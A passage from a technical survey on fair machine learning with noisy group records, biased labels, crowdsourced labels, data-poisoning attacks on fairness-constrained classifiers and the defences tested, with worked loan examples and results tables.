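The √α bound for equal opportunity also requires a reasonable share of good applicants in every group. The conference version by Blum and colleagues omits this condition, but their later version adds it, and the theorem fails without it. Suppose two groups are equally large, and half of the first group repays but only about 2% of the second. At α = 1%, the adversary can double the number of repaid loans in the second group by adding records that look like defaults. A perfect classifier's measured true positive rate there falls to 50%. The correction that loses the least accuracy is to refuse half of the first group's good applicants, which lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. If α and the second group's repayment rate fall in proportion, the loss stays at 12.5 points.

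The assumption that H contains an exactly fair classifier is easy to satisfy for demographic parity, because any class that includes a constant rule satisfies it. But the guarantee relative to h* may then be weak. In the loan table, even if the lender can use a different rule for each group, only approving everyone or approving no one gives exact parity. So h* approves everyone and has an error of 40%, and the theorem guarantees only an error close to that.

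The expanded class contains much better classifiers. The lender could approve applicants with high scores in the larger group, and those with high or middle scores in the smaller group plus a random 19.4% of the rest. Both groups would have an approval rate of 63.75%, and the error would be 15.4%, slightly below the 16% of the original rule that approved only high scores.

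## Noisy group membership and biased labels

The limits for malicious noise assume an adversary who plants whatever records do the most harm. Most errors in loan files have more ordinary causes. Applicants conceal their race because they fear discrimination, lenders guess it from surnames and addresses, and loan officers mark good borrowers as bad risks. A lender that knows how such errors arise can often correct for them.

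### Random errors shrink the measured gap

Suppose a lender has two groups of equal size and approves 60% of the first and 40% of the second. A database fault then records a random 20% of each group's members as belonging to the other group. Of the people recorded in the first group, 80% truly belong to it and 20% belong to the second, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. The rate for the second recorded group is 44%. The gap in the recorded data is therefore 12 points instead of the true 20.

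Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, proved that errors of this kind shrink the gap by the same factor for every classifier. Let q₁ be the share of people recorded in group 1 who really belong to group 0, and q₀ the share recorded in group 0 who really belong to group 1. If the true approval rates are r₁ and r₀, the recorded rates are

- (1 − q₁)r₁ + q₁r₀ in group 1
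- q₀r₁ + (1 − q₀)r₀ in group 0

Subtracting the second from the first gives

recorded gap = (1 − q₁ − q₀) × true gap

The factor is 0.6 in the example. A lender that wants a true disparity of at most ε should therefore train on the recorded groups with a tolerance of (1 − q₁ − q₀)ε, which is 6 points if ε is 10. It can use any training method that accepts a tolerance. (One line in the paper's main text has the factor on the wrong side, but the proof in the appendix is right.)

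The derivation assumes that the misplaced members of a group have the same approval rate as its other members. This holds if the errors are random and the classifier doesn't use the recorded group as a feature.

The lender also has to know q₁ and q₀, which are not the same as the rates at which records flip. Suppose the first group is only 10% of applicants and 20% of each group's records still flip. Out of 100 applicants, 8 members of the small group are recorded correctly and 18 members of the large group are wrongly recorded as belonging to the small one. So q₁ is 18 out of 26, or 69%, q₀ is 3%, and the factor is 0.28. A true gap of 20 points would appear as 5.6, and a tolerance of 10 points would have to become 2.8.

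For equal opportunity, the two shares must be calculated among people who repaid. Agarwal and colleagues' reduction needs a further adjustment because it compares each group with the overall rate, and errors can change the groups' recorded sizes. Halving the corrected tolerance is always safe.

Correcting the gap also magnifies sampling error. With a factor of 0.6, the lender needs 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many examples for the same margin of error.

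Lamy and colleagues tested the correction on COMPAS with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction. They flipped the recorded race of a random 15% of the people and measured disparity by true race. The corrected tolerance kept the demographic parity disparity close to the chosen limit and reduced accuracy only slightly. Training on the same data without a correction produced a disparity far above the limit. A third method, meant to repair the individual records first, reduced accuracy much more.

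Errors in recorded group membership can also be one-sided, as when members of a minority conceal their group but nobody else has a reason to. On 3,738 law student records with a true concealment rate of 20%, the correction still worked well when the estimate of that rate was slightly wrong. Existing algorithms can estimate such error rates from the noisy data alone.

### Solving for the true rates

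With more than two groups, a single factor is not enough. In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020) instead estimate each group's true rate by solving a system of equations. They assume the lender knows how likely a member of each group is to be recorded as a member of each other group. The lender could estimate these probabilities from a small verified sample, or from census data that link surnames and places to race.

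If the two equal groups in the example have 500 members each, the records show 280 approvals in the first and 220 in the second. The true numbers a and b satisfy

- 0.8a + 0.2b = 280
- 0.2a + 0.8b = 220

so a = 300 and b = 200, which are the true rates of 60% and 40%. Estimating approvals and group sizes separately also lets the method handle ratio measures such as predictive parity.

The learner minimises training loss subject to a constraint on the estimated rates. With enough data, the resulting deterministic classifier has a training loss no higher than that of the best fair classifier, and its fairness falls only slightly short of the target. This theorem assumes that the best fair classifier approves a reasonable number of people in every group. Its constants are so large that it requires billions of examples even for simple classes, so it mainly shows that more noise, smaller groups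 and richer classes all increase the number of examples needed. Errors in the estimated flip rates weaken the fairness guarantee in proportion to their size.

In the main experiment on the Adult income data, the records listed 30% of women as men and 10% of men as women. The constraint applied to the ratio of the two groups' rates of positive predictions, with the lower rate divided by the higher. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

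| Method | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% | 31% |
| Target ratio of 90%, ignoring the noise | 24% | 68% |
| Lamy and colleagues, loosest limit | 22% | 69% |
| Lamy and colleagues, middle limit | 33% | 85% |
| Lamy and colleagues, strictest limit | 65% | 99% |
| Estimated true rates, target of 70% | 23% | 74% |
| Estimated true rates, target of 90% | 24% | 85% |

Estimating the true rates gave the best trade-off, but the stricter version had an error of 24%, the same as always predicting a low income. The ratios come from test data with the same errors in the group records, which makes every method look fairer than it was.

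### Groups that applicants report in private

Sometimes the errors are deliberate. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) points out that credit card companies could not ask applicants for their race but had to prove that their decisions didn't discriminate. The paper proposes randomised response, in which each applicant reports their true group with a fixed probability t and otherwise names another group at random. With two groups and t = 80%, the lender gets the same records as in the opening example. It never learns anyone's group for certain, because a given answer is only four times as likely from a member of that group as from a member of the other.

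Mozannar and colleagues proved that if the classifier doesn't use the reported group, exact parity between reported groups is equivalent to exact parity between true groups. This holds for any number of groups and for every measure they consider, including equalized odds and predictive parity. Any disparity between true groups looks smaller when measured between reported groups.

A classifier that uses the reported group can hide a large disparity. Suppose each group has 100 members, 20 of whom reported the wrong group, and other features reveal everyone's true group.

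| True group | Reported group | Members | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 80 | 50 |
| First | Second | 20 | 20 |
| Second | First | 20 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 80 | 30 |

Both reported groups have an approval rate of 50%, but the rates for the true groups are 70% and 30%. This mismatch is a particular danger with post-processing, which sets a separate rule for each reported group.

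Their learner avoids the problem by adapting Woodworth and colleagues' two-step procedure. The first step runs Agarwal and colleagues' reduction with the reported groups to get a classifier that uses only the other features. The second step corrects this classifier using the reported group, but calculates how each choice of approval probabilities would affect the true groups. This is possible because the chance of a false report is known and doesn't depend on the features. The second step again makes the fairness guarantee independent of the richness of H.

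Privacy increases the number of examples an audit needs. For two groups, the number that suffices in Mozannar and colleagues' theorem on equalized odds grows as C⁴, where C = t/(2t − 1). At t = 80%, C is 1.33 and this number is about three times what it would be with truthful reports. At t = 55%, it is more than 900 times as large. Mozannar and colleagues also give an audit for data in which only some people disclose their group.

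Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, go further and design the random reports to reduce unfairness. They minimise the gap between reported groups in the share of positive labels, within a privacy limit. They prove that this also reduces the unfairness of classifiers that no other classifier in the class beats on both accuracy and fairness. In their experiments, the method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than leading pre-processing and post-processing methods. However, it shrinks the gap by randomising the group column and leaves the labels unchanged, so it can only affect learners that use that column. It has no effect on ordinary ERM trained on the other features.

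### Group errors that are not random

The table of hidden approvals can also arise when the classifier ignores the recorded group, if errors in that record are correlated with a feature the classifier uses. This could happen if wealthier members of one group conceal their membership and the classifier uses wealth. The shrinkage factor does not hold when errors are correlated in this way.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, bounded the gap between a group's true and recorded approval rates for any pattern of errors in group membership. If a share γ of a group's members are recorded in the wrong group, and the group's recorded size is still correct, the gap is at most γ. In the table, γ is 20% and the gap is 20 points for both groups, so the bound can't be improved in general.

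Their first method enforces the constraint for every population that could have produced the records. The learner must stay within the tolerance even if an opponent replaces up to a share γ of each recorded group with any other people. This is safe but very cautious. If each group's approval rate must be within 10 percentage points of the overall rate and γ is 20%, the only policies certain to comply are approving everyone and approving no one.

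The second method also uses a small dataset with both true and recorded groups, from which the lender estimates the share of each recorded group that belongs to each true group. The opponent then assigns people in each recorded group to true groups in the worst way that agrees with these shares. Suppose the classifier approves 5% of each of two equal recorded groups and γ is 20%. The first method must allow for a true group with an approval rate of 25%, which is impossible because there aren't enough approvals. The second allows for at most 10%, the rate if every approved person belonged to the same true group.

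An exact version of the second method converges to a nearly optimal randomised classifier, but it must solve a hard non-convex problem in every round. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a faster version without that convergence guarantee.

The main test used the Adult data with three racial groups. Each group's true positive rate could be at most 5 points below the overall rate. Ordinary training had an error of 14.5% and exceeded this limit by 2.3 points. Training with the true groups met the limit with an error of 14.6%. When the group records were wrong, the two robust methods had the following errors.

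| Wrong group records | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 15.7% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 15.8% |
| 40% | 20.9% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 21.8% |

Both robust methods met the fairness limit on average, within sampling error. Training on the incorrect group records as if they were right kept the error low, but the violation grew with the noise. However, the robust methods raised the error a lot for a dataset on which ordinary training missed the limit by only 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues also generated the mistakes in the group records at random, so the robust methods protected against patterns that weren't in the data.

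An adversary who chooses which group records to change is harder to resist. Celis and colleagues, whose limits for this adversary came up under malicious noise, train with two modified constraints. Let α be the share of records the adversary changes, τ the required ratio between the groups' approval rates, and m a lower bound on each group's approvals under the best fair classifier, as a share of all applicants. Apart from an allowance for sampling, the learner:

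- lowers the required ratio to τ × ((1 − α/m)/(1 + α/m))², which keeps the best fair classifier among the candidates;
- requires approvals in each recorded group to make up at least m − α of all applicants, which excludes classifiers whose measured ratio a few altered records could transform.

With enough data, the true ratio falls short of τ by at most about 8ατ/(m − 2α). For τ = 80% and m = 10%, this bound is 6.5 percentage points at α = 0.1%, but at α = 1% it is 80 points and guarantees nothing. If m is below one eighth, any learner that guarantees a shortfall much smaller than α/(20m) has an excess error of at least 5 percentage points on some populations.

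On artificial data where such an adversary chose the errors, this method was much more accurate at the same level of fairness than the one that solves for the true rates. Knowing the average flip rates helps little when the flips are not random.

Robust optimisation also works for rankings. The usual measure of a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compute the AUC separately for each pair of groups, taking the person who repaid from one group and the person who defaulted from the other. They require every value to match the overall AUC. Each comparison uses two group records, so errors matter more. If 20% of records are wrong, at least one is wrong in 36% of pairs.

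They extend Wang and colleagues' bound and first method to pairs, and use pre-trained vision-language models to estimate how many group records are wrong. When they flipped up to 50% of the group records in Adult and in a deepfake detection dataset, the gaps between group AUCs grew clearly under existing methods. Their method preserved fairness better on tabular data and images.

### Errors in the labels

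Wrong labels don't distort the disparity measured under demographic parity, although the classifier is still trained to match them. Equal opportunity and equalized odds use labels in their constraints, so wrong labels can make even a perfect classifier fail the constraint, as happened under malicious noise.

Yet equal opportunity can be the better choice when the errors have a certain structure. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that an equal opportunity constraint can improve accuracy on the true data, leading ERM to the most accurate classifier even when the training data are heavily biased.

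In their model, the best classifier may use a different rule for each group. It approves the same share of both groups, and each person's true outcome differs from its decision with the same fixed probability. The larger group's records are correct. The smaller group's records can have two kinds of bias:

- Under-representation: each example of someone who repaid goes missing with a fixed probability. Examples of people who defaulted may also go missing, at a different rate.
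- Labelling bias: each person who repaid has a fixed probability of appearing as a defaulter.

Suppose the larger group has 800 applicants and the smaller has 200, and the best classifier approves half of each group and is right 90% of the time. Biased loan officers have recorded 60% of the smaller group's repaid loans as defaults.

| Group and best decision | Truly repaid | Truly defaulted | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as defaulted |
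|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, approve | 360 | 40 | 360 | 40 |
| Larger, refuse | 40 | 360 | 40 | 360 |
| Smaller, approve | 90 | 10 | 36 | 64 |
| Smaller, refuse | 10 | 90 | 4 | 96 |

On the recorded labels, the best classifier makes 148 mistakes, while one that refuses everyone in the smaller group makes 120. Ordinary ERM therefore chooses the second, which has a true error of 18%, compared with 10% for the best classifier.

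Equal opportunity prevents this. The best classifier approves 360 of the 400 repaid loans in the larger group and 36 of the 40 recorded repaid loans in the smaller, 90% in each case. The bias removed repaid loans from both rows of the smaller group in equal proportion, so it didn't change the true positive rate. Refusing the whole smaller group gives a true positive rate of zero there. To satisfy the constraint, the learner would have to refuse the larger group too, which makes 440 recorded mistakes. Constrained ERM therefore returns the best classifier.

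Other constraints work in fewer cases, because the best classifier may violate them on the biased data. The next table gives that classifier's measured gaps in this example under each kind of bias.

| Bias in the smaller group | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of repaid loans recorded as defaults | 0 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| 60% of repaid loans missing | 17 points | 0 points | 0 points |

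Equalized odds fails with labelling bias, and demographic parity fails with under-representation. With 60% of the repaid loans missing, ordinary ERM would still find the best classifier here, so a demographic parity constraint would only do harm. Blum and Stangl also consider increasing the weight of the smaller group's repaid loans until their share matches the larger group's. In the first case, the required weight is 4, and ERM then recovers the best classifier without a constraint.

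### Where the recovery fails

Recovery requires a large enough unbiased group and labels that aren't too noisy. In the example, the unbiased group is large enough that recovery fails only if the records mislabel every repaid loan in the second group. If the groups were equally large and the best classifier were right only 70% of the time, ordinary ERM would go wrong once the records mislabelled more than 29% of the second group's repaid loans. The constraint would raise that threshold to 57%, beyond which refusing everyone in both groups would make the fewest recorded mistakes.

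The errors must also be spread evenly. If the loan officers had mislabelled 60 people whom the best classifier approves and none of those it refuses, the smaller group would have 30 recorded repaid loans in the first row and 10 in the second. The best classifier's measured true positive rate in that group would be 75% instead of 90%, and the constraint would exclude it.

The most questionable assumption is that the groups truly repay at equal rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this isn't always realistic, but cite offences that groups commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates. A lender can't check the assumption from its records, because the biased records in the example are identical to correct records from a population in which only 20% of the smaller group repays. In that population, refusing the whole group would be the most accurate rule, and the constraint would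 raise the error from 12% to 14.8%. The case for the constraint therefore depends on outside evidence that the labels are biased.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) drops the assumption of uniform noise in the true outcomes. It extends the theorem to any distribution and any hypothesis class, provided that the most accurate classifier in the class is fair and robust and the bias satisfies some simple conditions.

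### Labels from a crowd

Tasks such as spotting abusive comments may have no reliable labels, only the opinions of several annotators. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) studied how combining those opinions affects the disparity in the labels.

If annotators make independent mistakes and enough of them are competent, the demographic parity disparity of their majority vote approaches that of the true labels exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. When every annotator is right 80% of the time, the two disparities differ by at most 2 × 0.8ᴿ for R annotators. This bound is 17 percentage points for 11 annotators and less than 1 point for 25. The disparity still converges if more than 62.5% of annotators have this accuracy, even if the rest are always wrong.

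Shared bias can have the opposite effect. Suppose 25 annotators each give a positive label to 55% of items from one group and 45% from the other, and their labels are independent within each group. The majority vote is then positive for about 69% and 31% of items, so a 10-point disparity grows to about 39 points. Singer and colleagues prove a general upper bound on this growth, and the bound here is 47 points. Competent annotators tend to agree because they respond to the same content, so the independence assumption best fits a crowd that is mostly guessing.

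Their algorithm, FairCrowd, adjusts the combined labels to meet a chosen tolerance. It starts from an estimated probability that the true label is positive, such as the share of positive votes, and sets a different cut-off for each group. For a group that makes up a share p of the items, the cut-off is ½ + c/(2p) if the group has too many positive labels and ½ − c/(2p) if it has too few. Here c plays the same role as the penalty on the gap in Agarwal and colleagues' reduction. Five annotators can produce only six vote shares, so many items may fall exactly on a cut-off. The algorithm labels those items at random. FairCrowd did better than earlier methods on artificial data and on two crowdsourced datasets, Crowd Judgement and Jigsaw Toxicity.

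The demographic parity constraint does not depend on the true labels, so FairCrowd reduces disparities whether they are real or were introduced by the annotators.

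## Poisoning attacks on fair learners and the defences tested

The theorems on malicious noise assume an adversary with unlimited computing power and a population chosen to favour it. Between 2020 and 2022, several teams tested what weaker attackers could do by poisoning training data, which means adding or altering records to change what a classifier learns.

### Attacks on unconstrained classifiers

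Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, added artificial records whose feature values stayed within the range of the real data. An algorithm adjusted the records so that the retrained classifier would refuse more of the disadvantaged group and approve more of the advantaged one. They tested one attacker who knew the classifier and its training data, and another who had only separate data from the same population and prepared the records against a substitute model.

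The attacks targeted logistic regression and linear SVMs, on artificial data and on 6,167 COMPAS records. They increased disparity in every setting but reduced accuracy only moderately. An attack designed only to cause errors affected fairness much less. Poisoned records prepared against logistic regression also worked well against naive Bayes and SVMs, but less well against decision trees and random forests. The attack that used a substitute model became erratic once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, and sometimes reduced accuracy so much that a lender would notice.

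In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) tested two more attacks on a classifier trained with the hinge loss. The influence attack increases a weighted sum of the prediction loss and the covariance that Zafar and colleagues' constraint limits. The anchoring attack plants records near real ones, giving them the same group but the opposite label. In the experiments, each planted record copied a real one exactly except for the reversed label, as in Blum and colleagues' worst case for equalized odds.

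Both attacks increased the demographic parity and equal opportunity disparities between men and women on the German, COMPAS and drug-use datasets. The influence attack was the most effective, though it chose its records using the test data, which a real attacker would rarely have. The anchoring attack usually harmed fairness more than Solans and colleagues' method. Both papers present their results mainly as graphs, with few exact numbers.

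### Whether a constraint makes a classifier more fragile

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, attacked constrained learners. They trained logistic regression without a constraint, with Agarwal and colleagues' reduction at tolerances of 10 points and 1 point, and with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. They measured fairness by equalized odds.

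The attacker added records equal to 10% of the clean data, or about 9% of the resulting training set. In the weaker attack, the attacker could only choose which real records to add, while in the stronger one they could also reverse the labels of those records. The table gives error and disparity on clean test data. For poisoned training data, each entry gives the highest error and the largest disparity across several versions of the attack, so the two figures may come from different versions.

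| Training data | No constraint | Reduction, 10 points | Reduction, 1 point | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, clean | 6%, 21 points | 6%, 11 points | 7%, 6 points | 13%, 7 points |
| COMPAS, real records added | 12%, 26 points | 19%, 29 points | 27%, 37 points | 29%, 53 points |
| COMPAS, labels also reversed | 15%, 28 points | 24%, 28 points | 29%, 39 points | 32%, 55 points |
| Adult, clean | 6%, 7 points | 6%, 7 points | 6%, 4 points | 7%, 3 points |
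| Adult, real records added | 6%, 6 points | 8%, 6 points | 8%, 12 points | 11%, 19 points |
| Adult, labels also reversed | 11%, 6 points | 15%, 18 points | 19%, 23 points | 19%, 34 points |

The constrained classifiers lost more accuracy, and a stricter tolerance generally made the drop larger. On Adult, the two strictest classifiers did no better than always predicting a low income, which has an error of 19%.

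Chang and colleagues argue that fairness constraints give groups equal importance regardless of size, so a record in a small group has more influence. Their most effective attack placed most of its records in the rarest combination of group and label. On COMPAS, that combination had about 152 of the 2,111 clean training records, and the attacker added 211. If all 211 went there, a classifier that got every genuine record right and every added one wrong would have a measured accuracy of only 42% in that combination. To equalise this rate between the groups, the learner must either fit some of the added records or make more mistakes in the other group.

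With a 1-point tolerance, the constrained classifier got about 20% of the added records right, while the unconstrained one got almost none. The constrained classifiers also lost more accuracy in the larger group than in the smaller one.

The evidence on disparity is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Chang and colleagues conclude that poisoning can make a constrained classifier more discriminatory than an unconstrained one, but they tested the unconstrained classifier only against the version of the attack designed to reduce accuracy. When every classifier faced that version with reversed labels, the disparity on COMPAS was 28 points for the unconstrained classifier and 13, 19 and 25 points for the constrained ones. The constrained classifiers still had much higher errors, 24% to 32% compared with 15%. On Adult, results from the same version support the conclusion for the two strictest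 classifiers, whose disparities were 21 and 27 points, compared with 6 for the unconstrained one.

The clean data were also unusually easy to classify. Logistic regression is only about 67% accurate on the full COMPAS data, so Chang and colleagues first removed the 40% of records with the highest loss, which raised accuracy to 94%. The removed records then made up 80% of the pool available to the attacker. The "real records" in the table were therefore mostly hard-to-classify records that the test data excluded. An attacker choosing among ordinary records would probably do less damage.

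*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presents a similar framework that can attack accuracy and fairness together, and leaves defences to future work.

### Making an unfair classifier look fair

An attacker can also cancel the fairness constraint without reducing accuracy. Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, studied an attacker who can change labels and group records but not features. If classifiers don't use the group, changing only the group records leaves their errors unchanged but can make the most accurate one look fair.

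In the loan table, the high-only rule has a true positive rate of 90% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller. If the attacker moves 29 of the smaller group's 40 refused good applicants into the larger group's records, the measured rates become 85.1% (450/529) and 84.5% (60/71). A learner with an equal opportunity tolerance of 1 point would then choose the high-only rule, even though its true disparity is still 30 points.

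Jo and colleagues proved that the smallest share of records an attacker must change to achieve exact measured equality is

d × r₀ / max(t, 1 − t)

Here r₀ is the share of all applicants who belong to the smaller group and repay, t is the overall true positive rate, and d is the distance between t and the smaller group's own rate. For the loan table, this gives 0.25 × 0.1/0.85, or 2.9%. The attack requires less corruption as the smaller group shrinks. The formula applies when the attacker's target is the single most accurate classifier. To promote a different classifier, the method first changes labels to make that classifier the most accurate.

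Their experiment used 6,000 artificial records with two features and changed 3.2% of the training data. It tested Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, Celis and colleagues' method for adversarial group errors, and *FR-Train* (2020), a defence that uses a small set of clean records. The table gives the test error and the largest gap between either group's true positive rate and the overall rate.

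| Training data | Covariance constraint | Celis and colleagues | FR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21%, 5 points | 19%, 6 points | 21%, 3 points |
| Random labels reversed | 23%, 1 point | 25%, 3 points | 24%, 2 points |
| Random group records changed | 21%, 6 points | 13%, 18 points | 19%, 4 points |
| Chang and colleagues' attack | 22%, 2 points | 22%, 3 points | 23%, 2 points |
| Jo and colleagues' attack | 15%, 14 points | 12%, 19 points | 18%, 8 points |

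An unconstrained classifier had an error of 12% and a disparity of 19 points. The attack moved every learner towards that classifier, so error fell as disparity rose, and a lender that monitored only accuracy would see an improvement.

Celis and colleagues' method stopped having any effect because its loosened fairness limit allowed the unfair classifier. Even random changes to group records were nearly enough to cause this. The result is consistent with their guarantee, which was already useless at 1% corruption in the earlier example with small groups.

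Chang and colleagues' attack did not increase disparity for any of the three learners, possibly because it is designed mainly to cause errors.

### Defences that look for bad records

FR-Train trains the classifier against two other models, called discriminators. The first predicts a person's group from the classifier's prediction. If the prediction doesn't help even the best possible discriminator, the mutual information between prediction and group is zero and the classifier satisfies demographic parity. The second discriminator distinguishes training records, paired with the classifier's predictions, from the clean validation records. The classifier is trained to make both tasks difficult. *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the second discriminator also supplies weights for the training records, which give cleaner records more influence once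 the discriminator is accurate.

FR-Train depends on having clean records, which Konstantinov and Lampert also recommend. In Jo and colleagues' tests, it resisted their attack better than the other two learners, but its disparity still rose from 3 to 8 points. They note that earlier work had not studied FR-Train under adversarial changes to group records.

*Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) proposes dropping suspicious records instead. Its algorithm keeps records with a low loss, but limits how many come from each combination of group and label, and adjusts these limits during training to reduce disparity. Finding the best selection is a multidimensional knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within several limits at once), which is NP-hard.

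This approach relies on bad records having a high loss. That holds for Chang and colleagues' attack, since the unconstrained classifier misclassified almost all the added records. The approach should work poorly against Jo and colleagues' attack, which changes the group column, because the loss of a classifier that ignores that column stays the same.

Newer attack studies have not settled how well constrained learners resist poisoning. The attack in *Adversarial Bias* (2025) repeatedly trains a substitute model to choose the records that most increase the gap between the groups' predicted probabilities. On four base models, it harmed fairness more than earlier attacks did, but the paper leaves fairness-enhanced models to future work. Chang and colleagues and Jo and colleagues tested constrained learners that, except for Celis and colleagues' method, date from 2020 or earlier. Neither team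 tested the newer augmented Lagrangian methods for neural networks.

### Training for the worst reweighting

Past loans can also be misleading because the mix of applicants changes. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) addresses this by requiring a classifier to be fair under a range of weightings of the training examples. If each weight in the loan table can rise or fall by up to 20%, the worst case for the high-only rule multiplies the weights of approved good applicants by 1.2 in the larger group and 0.8 in the smaller, and does the reverse for refused good applicants. The true positive rates become 93% and 50%, so the disparity grows from 30 points to 43. A learner that allows for this must choose a rule that meets the fairness constraint with some margin.

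Requiring a classifier to be fair under every permitted reweighting of the training records can, in principle, also protect against planted records. If the permitted weightings include the one that gives every planted record a weight of zero, the classifier must be fair on the clean sample that remains. A 20% limit on changes to the weights rules out that weighting, and allowing zero weights for any small set of records makes the fairness requirement much stricter.

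Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, use risk measures from finance, which are equivalent to the average loss under the worst weighting in a given set. With two groups that make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the data, one of their measures equals

average loss + κ p₀p₁ × (gap between the groups' losses)

where κ is between 0 and 1. They state that the resulting classifier is robust to corrupted data. The penalty on the gap can be weak when one group is small, though. If the loss is the error rate, the high-only rule has a gap of 11.25 points, which adds at most 1.8 points to its error of 16%. It would still beat the high-and-middle rule, at 17.8% against 21%.

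*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) tested robust learners on the Adult and Dutch datasets, using a biased sample of the population for training. Ordinary logistic regression lost accuracy on test data, while the robust learners met the fairness requirement on both training and test data.

### Inputs altered at prediction time

An attacker can alter the features that a trained classifier receives instead of its training data, as when an applicant overstates their working hours. Removing bad training records doesn't prevent this. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the learner alters each training example to increase its loss and then trains on the altered version.

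In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) combined adversarial training with a demographic parity constraint on the Adult dataset. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network, both without sex as a feature. The constraint, enforced with an augmented Lagrangian method, limited the squared gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on altered examples. They tried five limits from 0.005 to 0.025, which correspond to gaps of 7 to 16 percentage points, and repeated each experiment three times with different data splits.

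The attacker could change six numerical features, such as age and hours worked, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. The next table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) and two disparities under attack. The constrained results use a limit of 0.015, or a 12-point gap in average probability. A positive gap means men have the higher rate.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, original inputs | Balanced accuracy, altered inputs | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
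|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76% | 64% | 24 points | +14 points |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74% | 72% | 19 points | +16 points |
| Logistic, adversarial and constrained | 69% | 67% | 9 points | −3 points |
| Network, ordinary | 78% | 63% | 24 points | +6 points |
| Network, adversarial | 78% | 74% | 19 points | +10 points |
| Network, adversarial and constrained | 74% | 71% | 10 points | −10 points |

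Adversarial training prevented most of the loss of accuracy and most of the increase in disparity under attack, but it barely changed the demographic parity gap on original inputs, which stayed at about 18 points. Adding the fairness constraint roughly halved that gap, and both constrained models were still more accurate under attack than ordinary models.

On the original inputs, however, the constrained models were less accurate, by 7.3 points for logistic regression and 4.0 for the network. If attacks affected applicants at random, they would have to affect more than about 70% of applicants for the constrained logistic model to have better balanced accuracy overall than the unconstrained one, or 32% for the network.

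Under attack, tightening the constraint's limit from 0.025 to 0.005 reversed the equal opportunity gap, from +10 to −20 points for logistic regression and from +2 to −23 for the network. The limit at which the gap reversed is uncertain because the gap varied by about 5 points between runs.

The reversal follows from the income difference between men and women in Adult, where about 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A classifier that gives positive predictions to 15% of each group can identify at most half of the high-earning men but could identify every high-earning woman. Rivas and Frank show that the gap reverses exactly when women's true positive rate rises relative to men's by more than the original gap. For logistic regression on the original inputs, men's rate fell by 15.8 points and women's rose by 4.5, a combined change of 20.3 points, which exceeded the original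 gap of 17.3.

Most of the improvement in demographic parity came from giving men fewer positive predictions. With logistic regression, men's rate fell by 8.4 points and women's rose by 1.

Rivas and Frank did not test a constrained model without adversarial training, so their experiment doesn't show whether combining the two methods improves on a fairness constraint alone. Their attacker tried to cause errors rather than increase disparity, and a stronger search for harmful inputs might do more damage.
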